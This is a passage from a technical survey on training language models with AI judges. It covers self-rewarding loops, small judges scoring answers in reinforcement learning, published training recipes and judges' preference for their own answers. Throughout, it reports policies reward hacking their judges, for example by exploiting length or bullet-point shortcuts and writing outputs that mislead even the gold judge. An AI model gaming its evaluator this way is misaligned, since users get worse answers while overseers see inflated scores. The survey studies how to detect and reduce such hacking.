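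The policy must also write a good answer before it can learn from it. Let $y^*(x)$ be the model's most probable answer to prompt $x$. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed by any method that only samples answers and checks their probabilities grows at least in proportion to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

If the best answer typically has a probability of one in a thousand, training needs thousands of samples. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can, in theory, avoid needing so many samples, but the proof requires further assumptions about the model.

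### How far a model can improve itself

Sharpening implies a definite ceiling. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop in which the reward is the current model's log-probability and the current model is also the reference for the next round. Putting that reward into the formula for the best policy gives $\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_t^{\,1+1/\beta}$. If every round reaches this optimum, then after $T$ rounds

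$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)^{(1+1/\beta)^T}$$

With $\beta = 1$, three rounds raise every probability to the eighth power before rescaling. If a model starts with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for three answers, it ends with 0.83, 0.08 and 0.08. This is a large improvement if the first answer is correct, but if one of the others is correct, the model's chance of giving it falls from 30% to 8%.

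The order of the answers never changes. At best, this loop makes the model always give the answer it rated most probable at the start, so its final accuracy is the share of questions on which that answer was right. More rounds only bring it closer to that limit. The formula also predicts the loss of variety that Song and colleagues observed, although their experiments used written judgments.

A written judgment can rank answers differently from their probabilities, so a training loop that uses written judgments has a different limit from one that uses probabilities. The policy can improve until the judge can no longer recognize any of its answers as worse than the others. That limit can move if judging also improves, as it did slightly in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. But the judge may instead drift towards giving higher scores or preferring longer answers, and the loop can then keep changing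 the policy without improving it further.

Neither explanation accounts well for gains in chat, where questions often have no single right answer. A model might learn to write in a style that both it and GPT-4 prefer, which would raise the win rate even if the answers were no more useful. Models' preference for their own style of answer makes this more likely. Running the same loop with random labels would show how much of the gain comes from the judgments. In a similar comparison, Galatolo and Beloucif found that random labels could nearly match informative ones.

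A separate judge can avoid these limits, even if it is small, if it has learned something the policy hasn't. Tao and Li's 125-million-parameter judge had trained on 50,000 human labels, so its choices could pass on information about human preferences that a much larger policy lacked. Lee and colleagues' experiment on summaries was a less clear case. The judge and policy were the same size, but the judge had received general instruction training and the policy had been fine-tuned on Reddit summaries, so they had not learned exactly the same things.

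## Reinforcement learning with a small judge scoring every answer

When a judge scores every new answer during training, the training in effect becomes a search for the judge's mistakes. Small judges do much worse in this setting than on fixed datasets. Size is only part of the reason, because among some judges with nearly equal test results, the policy trained with one judge improved while the policy trained with another collapsed.

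Liu and colleagues ran the most thorough of these experiments. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which scored answers from the Tülu 3 preference data in whole numbers from 0 to 9. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters as small judges, using about 164,000 of these scored answers. The small judges scored every answer in GRPO runs with three policies: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 4B. The policies wrote eight answers to each prompt and trained for up to 1,200 steps, and the gold judge scored their progress on 1,000 held-out prompts. Because the gold judge supplied the small judges' training labels and the final scores, any gap between a policy's training score and its gold score comes from the small judge's failure to copy the gold judge.

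### Scoring without reasoning

Judges of all four sizes learned to score answers directly, without reasoning first. Most policies eventually got the top score of 9 from the judge that trained them. Their gold scores rose for a while and then fell, and every policy ended in severe reward hacking. With a larger judge, gold scores generally peaked higher and fell later.

With a larger judge, training could therefore run longer before the policy got worse. A developer who stopped training at the right moment would get a better policy from the 14-billion-parameter judge than from the 1.7-billion one. To find that moment, the developer needs a better measure of quality, such as a strong model that checks a few saved versions of the policy.

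The KL penalty ought to make hacking harder. Liu and colleagues normally left it out, so they tested it separately with the 14-billion-parameter judge and the Llama policy, at four strengths from 0.001 to 0.1. All four runs still ended in reward hacking. The formula for the best policy suggests why. At $\beta = 0.1$, overrating an answer by four points multiplies its odds by $e^{40}$, which is easily enough to turn a very rare kind of answer into the usual one. (GRPO rescales the scores, so the exact figure is different, but the conclusion is the same.)

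The 14-billion-parameter judge also received marking criteria that the gold judge had written for each prompt. This raised the fine-tuned judge's agreement with the gold judge from 87.8 to 89.7, but the policies still learned to exploit the fine-tuned judge.

### Reasoning before scoring

To make reasoning judges, Liu and colleagues first trained the Qwen 3 models to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its score. This is a form of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. They then trained the judges by reinforcement learning, with the reward

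$$1 - \frac{(\hat s - s)^2}{81}$$

where $s$ is the gold judge's score and $\hat s$ is the small judge's. The second stage mainly fixed formatting errors, which fell from 5–10% of judgments to less than 1%.

Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges kept improving by the gold judge's scoring, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Policies trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge peaked and then declined, though they peaked higher and fell less than those trained with a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

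Reasoning helped this much only when the judge had learned to reason from the gold judge. When Liu and colleagues skipped distillation and trained the 4- and 8-billion-parameter judges by reinforcement learning alone, the policies hacked them much as they had the non-reasoning judges. A Qwen 3 4B judge that was prompted to reason but not fine-tuned raised gold scores only a little.

The amount of reasoning mattered too. Liu and colleagues trained three 8-billion-parameter judges on short, medium and long reasoning from the gold judge. Before each score, these judges wrote an average of 43 tokens (words or pieces of words), 200 tokens and 982 tokens respectively. Policies hacked the short-reasoning judge most severely. Policies trained with the medium-reasoning judge were better, but on average still worse than those trained with the long-reasoning judge. Parameter count therefore understates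 how much computation a reasoning judge uses for each score.

The highest-scoring policies had learned to write outputs that mislead judges, including the gold judge, so their gold scores are poor evidence of quality. The experiment does show that a small judge can copy a large one so closely that they still agree on answers unlike any in the training data. The small judge also copies the large judge's weaknesses, so a policy that exploits the small judge exploits the gold judge as well. The gold score then keeps rising when it should fall and reveal the problem.

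The slow gains in the first several hundred steps may have been real improvements. Liu and colleagues think the later jump came when the policies found an effective way to get high scores. Human ratings of the earlier versions would help show whether the early gains were real.

### Equal agreement, opposite results

The table compares each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set with what happened to the policies it trained.

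| Judge | Agreement | Policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with marking criteria | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, long reasoning from the gold judge | 89.3 | High |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, medium reasoning from the gold judge | 86.0 | Intermediate |
| 8B, reasoning from reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, long reasoning from the gold judge | 85.9 | High |
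| 4B, reasoning from reinforcement learning alone | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, short reasoning from the gold judge | 79.9 | Reward hacking |

The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the gold judge slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter judge with distilled reasoning did, yet the policies trained with it collapsed. The test set had only 738 examples, so a two-point difference could be partly due to chance. But five judges had agreement between 85 and 88, and the policies trained with them turned out very differently.

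These figures are not shares of pairs. They are Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average squared difference between the two judges' scores for the same answer, and $D_e$ is what that average would be if the scores were paired at random. An alpha of 0.878 means the average squared difference is about 12% of what random pairing would give, and 0.859 means about 14%.

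An average like this barely reflects rare errors. Suppose again that one ordinary answer in 10,000 contains an invented citation, and that the judge gives these answers a 9 where the gold judge would give a 2. A test set of 738 answers has a 93% chance of containing none of them. Even in a very large test set, they would add only $49/10{,}000$, or about 0.005, to $D_o$.

Training is very sensitive to invented citations that the judge rewards, even if they are rare. Liu and colleagues had about 117,000 training prompts, so one pass with eight answers per prompt would produce about 940,000 answers. If one in 10,000 had an invented citation, there would be about 94 of them. If the judge gave one of these a high score and the other seven answers in its group the same lower score, its advantage would be $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight.

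With no KL penalty, the policy that maximizes the judge's score produces only the answers the judge scores highest. In a long enough run, the result therefore depends on whether those top scores are right, and a test of the judge on ordinary answers includes few or no answers that score this high.

This may also explain why the source of the reasoning matters so much. A judge that learns only to match scores can rely on any shortcut that works on ordinary answers, such as length or neat formatting, and a policy can then learn the shortcut without improving its answers. Reinforcement learning alone doesn't fix this, because the judge's reward depends only on its final score, and a score that is off by three points still earns 0.89. A judge that has to reproduce the gold judge's reasoning also has to learn what the gold judge checks.

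Judges that compared pairs of answers gave the same pattern, though here the more accurate judge did produce the better policy. Of two 8-billion-parameter judges, the one without reasoning matched the gold judge's choice on 90.0% of pairs, and the one with reasoning matched it on 94.8%. The Llama policy hacked the judge without reasoning but got high gold scores when trained with the reasoning judge.

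### Right verdicts for bad reasons

Reasoning judges with similar benchmark scores can also produce very different results. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 3 8B once with RRM-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model built for judging, and once with the general-purpose Qwen 3 14B. The judges were within one percentage point of each other on three public judging benchmarks. The policy kept improving with Qwen 3 14B as its judge but collapsed with RRM-32B, although the scores the judges gave rose steadily in both runs.

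The judges differed more in their reasons than in their verdicts. In an example from the paper, someone says a presentation went terribly, and the judge correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to a clinical one, but gives the sympathetic reply's bulleted list as its reason. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro compare such reasons with reference explanations. Among RRM-32B's correct verdicts, 37% to 62% had unsound reasons, depending on the benchmark, compared with 20% to 40% for Qwen 3 14B. A judge that really does choose answers for their bullet points will keep rewarding bullet points when the policy adds them to bad answers.

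Across the judges tested, the trained policy's average benchmark score had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with label accuracy, but 0.92 to 0.96 with the share of verdicts that were right for sound reasons. These figures seem to come from only about seven judges, one of which made its policy collapse, and a single extreme case can produce a very high correlation.

Lai and colleagues also trained judges by reinforcement learning, rewarding either any correct verdict or only correct verdicts with sound reasons. The table shows the policy's average benchmark score, which started at 53.9.

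| Judge's training | 8B judge | 14B judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 59.1 |
| Correct verdicts | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| Correct verdicts with sound reasons | 59.7 | 61.7 |

Moving from an 8-billion-parameter judge to a 14-billion-parameter one added one or two points. Training the judge on reasons added about as much, and an 8-billion-parameter judge trained this way did slightly better than an untrained 14-billion-parameter one. None of these comparisons used a judge smaller than the policy.

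Training on verdicts alone raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on one benchmark from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it also raised the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%. The same thing may have happened to Liu and colleagues' judges trained by reinforcement learning alone. But such judges did not make the policy collapse in Lai and colleagues' runs.

The gains in the table came mostly from chat benchmarks. On the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, every trained policy scored below the original model's 67.6, and one fell to 58.3. AI models grade much of the chat testing, so some of the chat gains may reflect what AI judges prefer rather than better answers.

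### How the judge reports its scores

A judge's instructions can matter as much as its size. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two prompted judges, Qwen 2.5 3B and gpt-oss-20b, on medical and scientific questions. Both judges were larger than the policies, which had 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters.

Each question came with a list of criteria, and the judge decided which ones the answer met. If $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $z_k$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

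$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

Criteria with negative weights describe faults. With weights of 5, 3 and −2, an answer that meets the first criterion, misses the second and has the fault scores $(5-2)/8$, or 0.375.

A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, graded the trained policies on four test sets. The table shows the average grade out of 100 across both policies and all four sets.

| Judge's instructions | 3B judge | 20B judge |
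|---|---|---|
| Critique, then true or false | 34.1 | 35.2 |
| Score from 0 to 10 | 34.4 | 36.3 |
| True or false, no critique | 34.9 | 35.0 |
| True or false, then critique | 35.9 | 35.3 |
| All criteria in one call | 32.9 | 34.8 |

With the standard instructions in the first row, the larger judge was ahead by about a point. Its lead grew to almost two points when scores ranged from 0 to 10, and disappeared when the judge gave its verdict before the critique. These differences are small, given that results on a single test usually varied by about a point between repeated runs, and once by seven.

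The 0-to-10 scale separates answers that a true-or-false verdict scores the same. GRPO provides no learning signal when every answer in a group gets the same score, which is the extreme case of the low reward variance that Razin and colleagues studied. With gpt-oss-20b as judge, the finer scale produced better policies in seven of eight comparisons, even though the judge's measured accuracy fell. Zhang and colleagues had to use a different accuracy formula for each kind of verdict, so the drop in accuracy is less certain than the improvement in the policies.

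The prompts may have differed in order as well as scale. In the published prompts, the true-or-false version asks for the explanation first, while the 0-to-10 version lists the score first, so some of the effect of the scale could come from the order. If the verdict-first row of the table is the fair comparison, the finer scale helped the larger judge by a point and hurt the smaller one by a point and a half.

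Ties in the scores don't fully explain the policies' grades either. When gpt-oss-20b gave only a verdict on the 1.7-billion-parameter policy's medical answers, every answer got the same reward in 39% of groups, compared with 6% when it wrote a critique first, yet the trained policies' medical grades were almost the same. The harm from ties was clearer when the 3-billion-parameter judge had to assess all criteria in one call. On science questions, this raised the share of groups with identical rewards from 5% to 25% for one policy and from 3% to 34% for the other, and grades fell on three of the four science tests.

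Putting the critique last helped with the 3-billion-parameter judge, whereas Liu and colleagues' judges needed to reason first. This may be because their successful judges had learned long reasoning from a strong model, while the 3-billion-parameter judge was only prompted for an explanation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's inaccurate critique can lead it to the wrong verdict, in which case reasoning first would help only when the reasoning is good.

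An appendix repeats the comparisons with Qwen 2.5 7B as the policy and the same model as its judge. The 0-to-10 scale did better on three of four tests. Putting the critique last also did better on three of four, but the score on one medical test fell from 53.3 to 49.8. These are the best scores from each run, with no measure of how much runs vary, so they are weak evidence that the effects carry over to larger policies.

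### Judges on questions with known answers

Mathematics questions remove the doubt about the gold judge, because a program can check the final answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the validation problems, and the policy started slightly below that. The judge saw each solution without the correct answer and voted eight times, and the average vote was the reward.

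With a judge smaller than the policy, the policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6%, well above what the judge could do alone, so a judge can train a policy to outperform it, at least for a while. Training the same policy with an exact answer checker raised its accuracy to 77.3%. With the judge, the policy then began reward hacking: its accuracy, measured against the correct answers, fell while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to whether the answers were right.

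Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, and the policy exploited the judge faster. Since the judge model was otherwise the same, this supports Liu and colleagues' finding that reasoning can matter more than parameter count.

Adding a critic slowed the hacking. The policy also acted as the critic, arguing that a solution was wrong and earning $1 - r$ when the solution earned $r$. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7% and stayed near its peak for much longer. Without a word limit, the critic learned to win with long arguments because the judge favoured them. Having the judge compare two solutions did not help, and the policy exploited comparisons faster than ordinary scoring.

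When no program can check the answers, a developer can't see when accuracy peaks. *Rufus-Air* (2026) deals with this by putting training against an 8-billion-parameter reward model last, so the policy has less time to exploit it.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested whether the judge's size relative to the policy matters, or only how good the judge is. Wang trained two small Qwen 2.5 policies on grade-school mathematics, using prompted judges that answered yes or no without reasoning. The table shows the runs with the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, which solved 33% of held-out problems at the start. AUC, measured before training, is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one.

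| Judge | AUC | Wrong answers accepted, before → late in training | Policy's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.76 | 43% → 99% | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 45% → 99% | 9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 45% → 91% | 11% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.84 | 27% → 86% | 25% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.83 | 27% → 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 28% → 76% | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.89 | 16% → 47% | 33% |

Every judge was larger than the policy, and none detectably improved its accuracy. The wrong answers that the judges accepted were mostly fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. One was right until the last line, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. Training on the true answers didn't clearly help this policy either, but it raised the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, more than training with any of the judges did.

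Within each family, the larger judge accepted fewer wrong answers. Size was a poor predictor across families, as the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters show. The judge's size relative to the policy was also a poor predictor of how soon hacking began. Qwen 2.5 3B has about six times as many parameters as the smaller policy, and Qwen 2.5 7B has about five times as many as the larger policy, but hacking began about three times sooner in the first pair. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, whose work Wang cites, reported a similar pattern in 2023. Policies exploited larger reward models less, but a policy with 6 billion parameters exploited its reward model about as much as one with 1.2 billion.

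Only one judge, Qwen 3 0.6B, was smaller than the policy it trained. That policy had 1.5 billion parameters, and its accuracy fell from 61% to about 47%. With a judge the same size as the policy, it fell to 43%. The smaller size made no visible difference, but both judges ended up accepting almost every wrong answer, so neither could do much worse than the other. The two models also solved about the same share of problems, so this was hardly a test of a weaker judge.

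The amount of training matters as well as the judge. In Wang's pair, hacking with the 3-billion-parameter judge was well under way once the policy had moved 5 to 7 nats from its starting point (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). With the 7-billion-parameter judge, hacking reached that stage at 13 to 16 nats. Sampling 40 answers and keeping the one the judge scores highest moves a policy by at most $\log 40 - 39/40$, or about 2.7 nats. Zhang and colleagues tried this with untrained policies and judges of 20 and 30 billion parameters, and the chosen answers scored 17 points higher on average than single answers. So a judge that fails after hundreds of training steps may still be useful for choosing among a few dozen answers.

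### When a test does predict training

In Wang's results, policies tended to eventually fool a judge less thoroughly if it had a higher AUC before training. The correlation across all 12 pairs of judge and policy was −0.69, with a wide 95% interval of −0.94 to −0.14. This partly contradicts the idea that test accuracy predicts little.

Two differences probably account for this. First, Wang's judges ranged from barely useful to fairly good, with AUCs from 0.68 to 0.89, while the judges in the most striking comparisons by Liu and colleagues and by Lai and colleagues had almost equal test scores. A test that separates good judges from bad ones may still fail to distinguish among the good ones. Second, Wang measured AUC on the policy's own answers to the kind of question used in training, whereas public benchmarks use other models' answers to other prompts.

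Closer matching seems to help elsewhere too. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well reward models judge answers for individual users, and reports that its benchmark predicts the quality of trained policies significantly better than other benchmarks do. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) changes the accuracy measure instead of the test data. Ordinary accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, although some do no harm in training and a few help. Giving more weight to harmful errors usually made the measure correlate better with the trained policy's performance, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

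Even a well-matched test measures a judge's accuracy only before training begins. When Kenton and colleagues gave their weakened judge a critique and a rebuttal to read, its verdicts were initially less accurate than those of the full judge with a critique alone. But both judges' verdicts got worse at a similar rate during training, and the policy trained against the weakened judge ended up almost as accurate as the one trained against the full judge. How quickly a judge's accuracy falls may matter more than how accurate it is at the start, and a developer can measure that decline only by training a policy against the judge.

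## What published training reports disclose

Companies that train large models have probably tried many judges in long runs, but they publish few comparisons of those judges. When recent reports do give the sizes of both the judge and the policy, the judge usually has at least as many parameters. Alibaba's Qwen 3 is a partial exception.

### Constitutional AI

Much of the current practice goes back to an early experiment at Anthropic. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) trained a chat assistant to avoid harmful answers using a short list of written principles, the "constitution", instead of human labels for harm. A helpful model first criticized and rewrote its own harmful answers, and the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewrites to get the starting policy. This policy wrote two answers to each of 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, and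 a judge chose the less harmful answer.

The judge was usually a pretrained language model with no chat training. Its prompt contained worked examples, the conversation, one of 16 principles picked at random, and the two answers, marked A and B. One principle was to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The prompt ended with "The answer is:", and the probabilities the judge assigned to A and B became the label, as in Lee and colleagues' later work. Training on these probabilities worked much better than rounding them to a definite choice.

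When the judge reasoned first, it usually committed to one answer, which pushed its probabilities close to 0% or 100%. Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting them to between 40% and 60%. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 99% label corresponds to a reward margin of 4.6 and a 60% label to a margin of 0.41, so the limit stopped any single comparison from having much influence. Without the limit, the trained policy gave more extreme answers.

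A reward model then learned from the judge's labels and from 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and the policy trained against that reward model.

Bai and colleagues also tested models of different sizes as judges, using 438 pairs of answers. Larger models were more accurate, and reasoning before judging improved their accuracy significantly. Based on this trend, they expected models with more than 52 billion parameters to compete with reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Their largest policies had 52 billion parameters, and the judge for those policies was apparently the same size. But they didn't train one policy with judges of several sizes, so the experiment can't show how much a more accurate judge improves the trained policy. They warned that AI supervision of stronger models may work only if the supervisor's abilities grow along with the policy's,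 which is an argument against keeping a small judge as policies grow.

Crowdworkers rated the policies trained this way as less harmful than policies trained on human labels for harm. But the comparison was somewhat biased against the human labels, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer answers that explained an objection over answers that dodged the question, whereas the older human labels had probably rewarded dodging.

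Training for too long led to reward hacking. Some policies became too harsh, or answered most harmful prompts with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The cause could be either the judge or the reward model trained on its labels.

### Nvidia's judges

Nvidia is unusually specific about the judges for its open Nemotron models. Its recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters, called the active parameters, for each token. Nemotron 3 Nano has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia built the judge from a Qwen 3 model with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active. The judge was therefore seven to eight times as large as the model it helped train, in both total and active parameters.

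Nvidia calls this judge a generative reward model, or GenRM, because it writes text before giving its scores. Nvidia chose it because earlier research had found that such judges generalize better than ordinary reward models, which reduces the risk of reward hacking. It was trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences and synthetic safety data, and its performance on two public judging benchmarks improved steadily during training.

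Nvidia built the judge for Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, from the same Qwen model. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), this judge follows written principles, which Nvidia used to guide the policy's behaviour on safety and on questions about its own identity. The judge scored answers throughout the main stage of reinforcement learning and again in a separate final stage.

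The largest Nemotron 3 model has a judge of the same size. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists 550 billion total parameters and 55 billion active for both the policy and the judge, a generative reward model (GenRM). Nvidia had also released a chat model and a reward model of equal size with the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024).

This pattern may owe as much to convenience as to any finding about size. A developer that has built one strong judge can reuse it for every model in a family, and the judge will be larger than all but the biggest of them. Nvidia reused Ultra's judge for the later Nemotron 3.5 Super, which has 120 billion parameters. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes training an "alignment teacher", a specialist in chat, with a new variant of that judge. A teacher's behaviour passes to the released model through distillation, so if the teacher learns to exploit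 its judge, the released model may pick up the same habits without training against that judge.

To speed up training, Nvidia penalized the new judge for long reasoning. This could make the judge easier to exploit, since short reasoning had that effect on Liu and colleagues' judges.

The developers also reduced the number of comparisons. Nano's developers sampled 16 answers to each prompt. Comparing every pair, as Nvidia did for the model in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), would take 120 comparisons per prompt, while comparing each answer with the next one in a cycle takes 16. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, Nvidia dropped the cyclical method it had used for Ultra and compared every answer with a fixed one from Google's Gemma 4 31B, which also takes 16. Once the policy beats a fixed opponent almost every time, a verdict alone may no longer separate good answers from better ones. Nvidia averaged the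 judge's scores on several criteria, which should preserve more of the difference.

### Models that judge themselves

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, judges its own answers on open-ended tasks. It compares them in pairs against written criteria, some of which are meant to prevent reward hacking. Moonshot first used preference data during supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to judge, then kept training the judge during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Those results provide outside information that a purely self-rewarding loop lacks, though skill at checking mathematics may not carry over well to judging essays.

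Moonshot used generative reward models more widely for the next version. According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), these models scored work in chat, coding, search and the creation of documents and other artifacts, on qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and appearance. Moonshot varied the scoring criteria to make reward hacking harder. The description of these reward models does not include their size. For one kind of task, synthetic visual puzzles, the judge was Kimi K2, the earlier model on which K2.5 is based. Tasks with verifiable solutions also had rule-based rewards, so the judges supplied only part of the training signal.

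DeepSeek also used a judge the same size as the policy. It trained DeepSeek-V3's reward model from V3's own fine-tuned checkpoint and used V3's votes on answers as another source of feedback.

If a developer keeps an old judge while the policy grows, the judge can end up smaller than the policy. *Kimi K3* (2026) introduces a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, so a judge the size of Kimi K2 would have only 37% as many parameters as the policy. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers a Flash model with 284 billion parameters and a Pro model with 1.6 trillion. A judge the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion, would be larger than Flash but less than half the size of Pro.

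### Judges from other developers

The Allen Institute for AI used offline labels to train its Olmo 3 Instruct models, including one with 7 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes two kinds of preference pair. A GPT model from OpenAI judged some of the pairs, and the others came from delta learning, which always labels the stronger model's answer as better. Each kind improved the policy on different tasks, and combining them gave the best overall result. The policy may therefore have learned something from the GPT labels that it couldn't learn from the simpler rule, but the two kinds of pair also contained different answers, which may explain the difference instead.

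*Olmo 3* is also unusual in reporting a failure. The developers tried to improve the previous generation's data by using better models to write the answers, but the policy did no better. It improved significantly once they chose pairs with a larger difference in quality, which fits the theory that mistakes on close pairs matter little. Before filtering, the GPT-judged data and the delta-learning data had similar length biases. At the 80th percentile, the answers in a pair differed by 538 and 564 tokens respectively, so the judge was not the only source of the bias.

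Qwen 3 is a rare recent case in which the judge had fewer parameters than the policy. Alibaba reported in 2025 that Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct scored some answers by comparing them with a reference answer. The largest Qwen 3 policy has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion for each token, while the judge uses all 72 billion of its own, so the judge does about three times as much computation per token. Comparing an answer with a reference is also easier than judging it on its own.

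The table lists the training setups where the developers identify both the policy and the judge. Active parameter counts are in brackets where they differ from the total.

| Policy | Policy's parameters | Judge | Judge's parameters | Judge's relative size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 175B | Reward model trained on human labels | 6B | Smaller |
| Constitutional AI | 52B | Pretrained model | 52B | Apparently the same |
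| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B (37B) | Reward model trained from the policy | 671B (37B) | Same |
| Qwen 3 | 235B (22B) | Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 72B | Smaller in total, larger in active parameters |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04T (32B) | Kimi K2 | 1.04T (32B) | Same |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 7B | GPT model | Unpublished | Unknown |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 30B (3B) | Fine-tuned Qwen 3 | 235B (22B) | Larger |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 120B (12B) | Fine-tuned Qwen 3 | 235B (22B) | Larger |
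| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550B (55B) | Nemotron 3 Ultra GenRM | 550B (55B) | Same |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 120B (12B) | Variant of the Ultra GenRM | 550B (55B) | Larger |

InstructGPT's policy had about 29 times as many parameters as its judge, by far the largest gap in the table. But that judge was trained on human labels, so InstructGPT is only weak evidence for training a policy on a small model's own preference labels.

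### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the parameter counts of their current commercial models, so even if they named every judge, outsiders couldn't tell which were smaller than the model being trained.

Research papers from these companies give more detail. The InstructGPT and Constitutional AI papers give exact sizes, but both date from 2022. Google researchers often identify models only by size class or product name. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, for example, the names show that the policy was larger than the judge, but not by how much. Those experiments also don't show that Google trains its commercial Gemini models this way.

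### What a training recipe can show

The table shows that developers use same-size and larger judges to train models with up to a trillion parameters. It can't show that a model's quality is due to its judge, because developers change many parts of a recipe at once. Between Nemotron 3 Ultra and Nemotron 3.5 Super, Nvidia changed the judge, the answers being compared, the method for combining scores and the training data. Nvidia then measured the policy's progress on an internal chat benchmark, which can't separate the effects of these changes.

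Reports also rarely describe failed runs. If a developer tried a small judge, saw the policy exploit it and switched to a larger one, the final report might mention only the larger judge. Small judges may be rare in these reports because they failed, or because large developers already had larger ones.

*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) criticizes recipes that mix many datasets because they don't show what each dataset contributes. It reports training the same base model separately on each of five datasets and comparing each result with the base model on the same tasks, with a 95% interval for every gain. A developer could test judges the same way by training copies of one policy on the same prompts with judges of different sizes.

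*Thomson* (2026) calibrates its judges against experts' preferences, but the experts can't review every change to a prompt or model. It therefore first uses a cheaper test to rule out judges whose scores are mostly noise. The test compares how much a judge's scores differ between answers with how much they vary when the judge scores the same answer repeatedly. Suppose that scores for different answers to a prompt have a standard deviation of 0.6, and repeated scores for the same answer have one of 0.5. Noise then accounts for $0.5^2/0.6^2$, or about 70%, of the variance. The test doesn't detect a consistent bias, because the bias stays the same each time the judge scores an answer.

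## Measurements of judges' preference for their own kind

A judge can score consistently and still overrate its own answers (self-preference) or those of related models, usually from the same developer (family preference). Both biases could matter in training, because the judge is often the policy itself, as with Kimi K2, or another model from the same developer. Most of the evidence comes from tests on fixed sets of answers, without training a policy on the judge's verdicts.

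The main difficulty in measuring this preference is that a judge may favour its own answers because they are better. If a model writes the better answer in 80% of pairs, it should pick its own answer 80% of the time, as a perfect judge would. The rate at which a model picks its own answers is therefore weak evidence of bias until an experimenter works out how often those answers are better.

### Separating favouritism from quality

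The simplest solution is to use questions with checkable answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, general knowledge and programming. In mathematics pairs with exactly one right answer, Qwen 2.5 72B was right 96.6% of the time when it picked its own answer, but it also picked its own answer 86% of the time when that answer was wrong.

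Both figures can be true because Qwen seldom had the wrong answer in these pairs. If, for example, it was right in 95 of 100, a judge that always chose Qwen would be right 95% of the time without reading anything. The 96.6% is therefore weak evidence of good judgment, and the 86% is more worrying.

Chat answers can't be checked this way, so Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores as the standard. Nine models answered 596 prompts, three trained annotators scored every answer on qualities such as helpfulness and completeness, and the same nine models scored the answers too. In simplified form, the score that judge $j$ gives is

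$$\tilde s = a_j + k_j\,s + \gamma_j\,[\text{own answer}] + \lambda_j\,[\text{relative's answer}]$$

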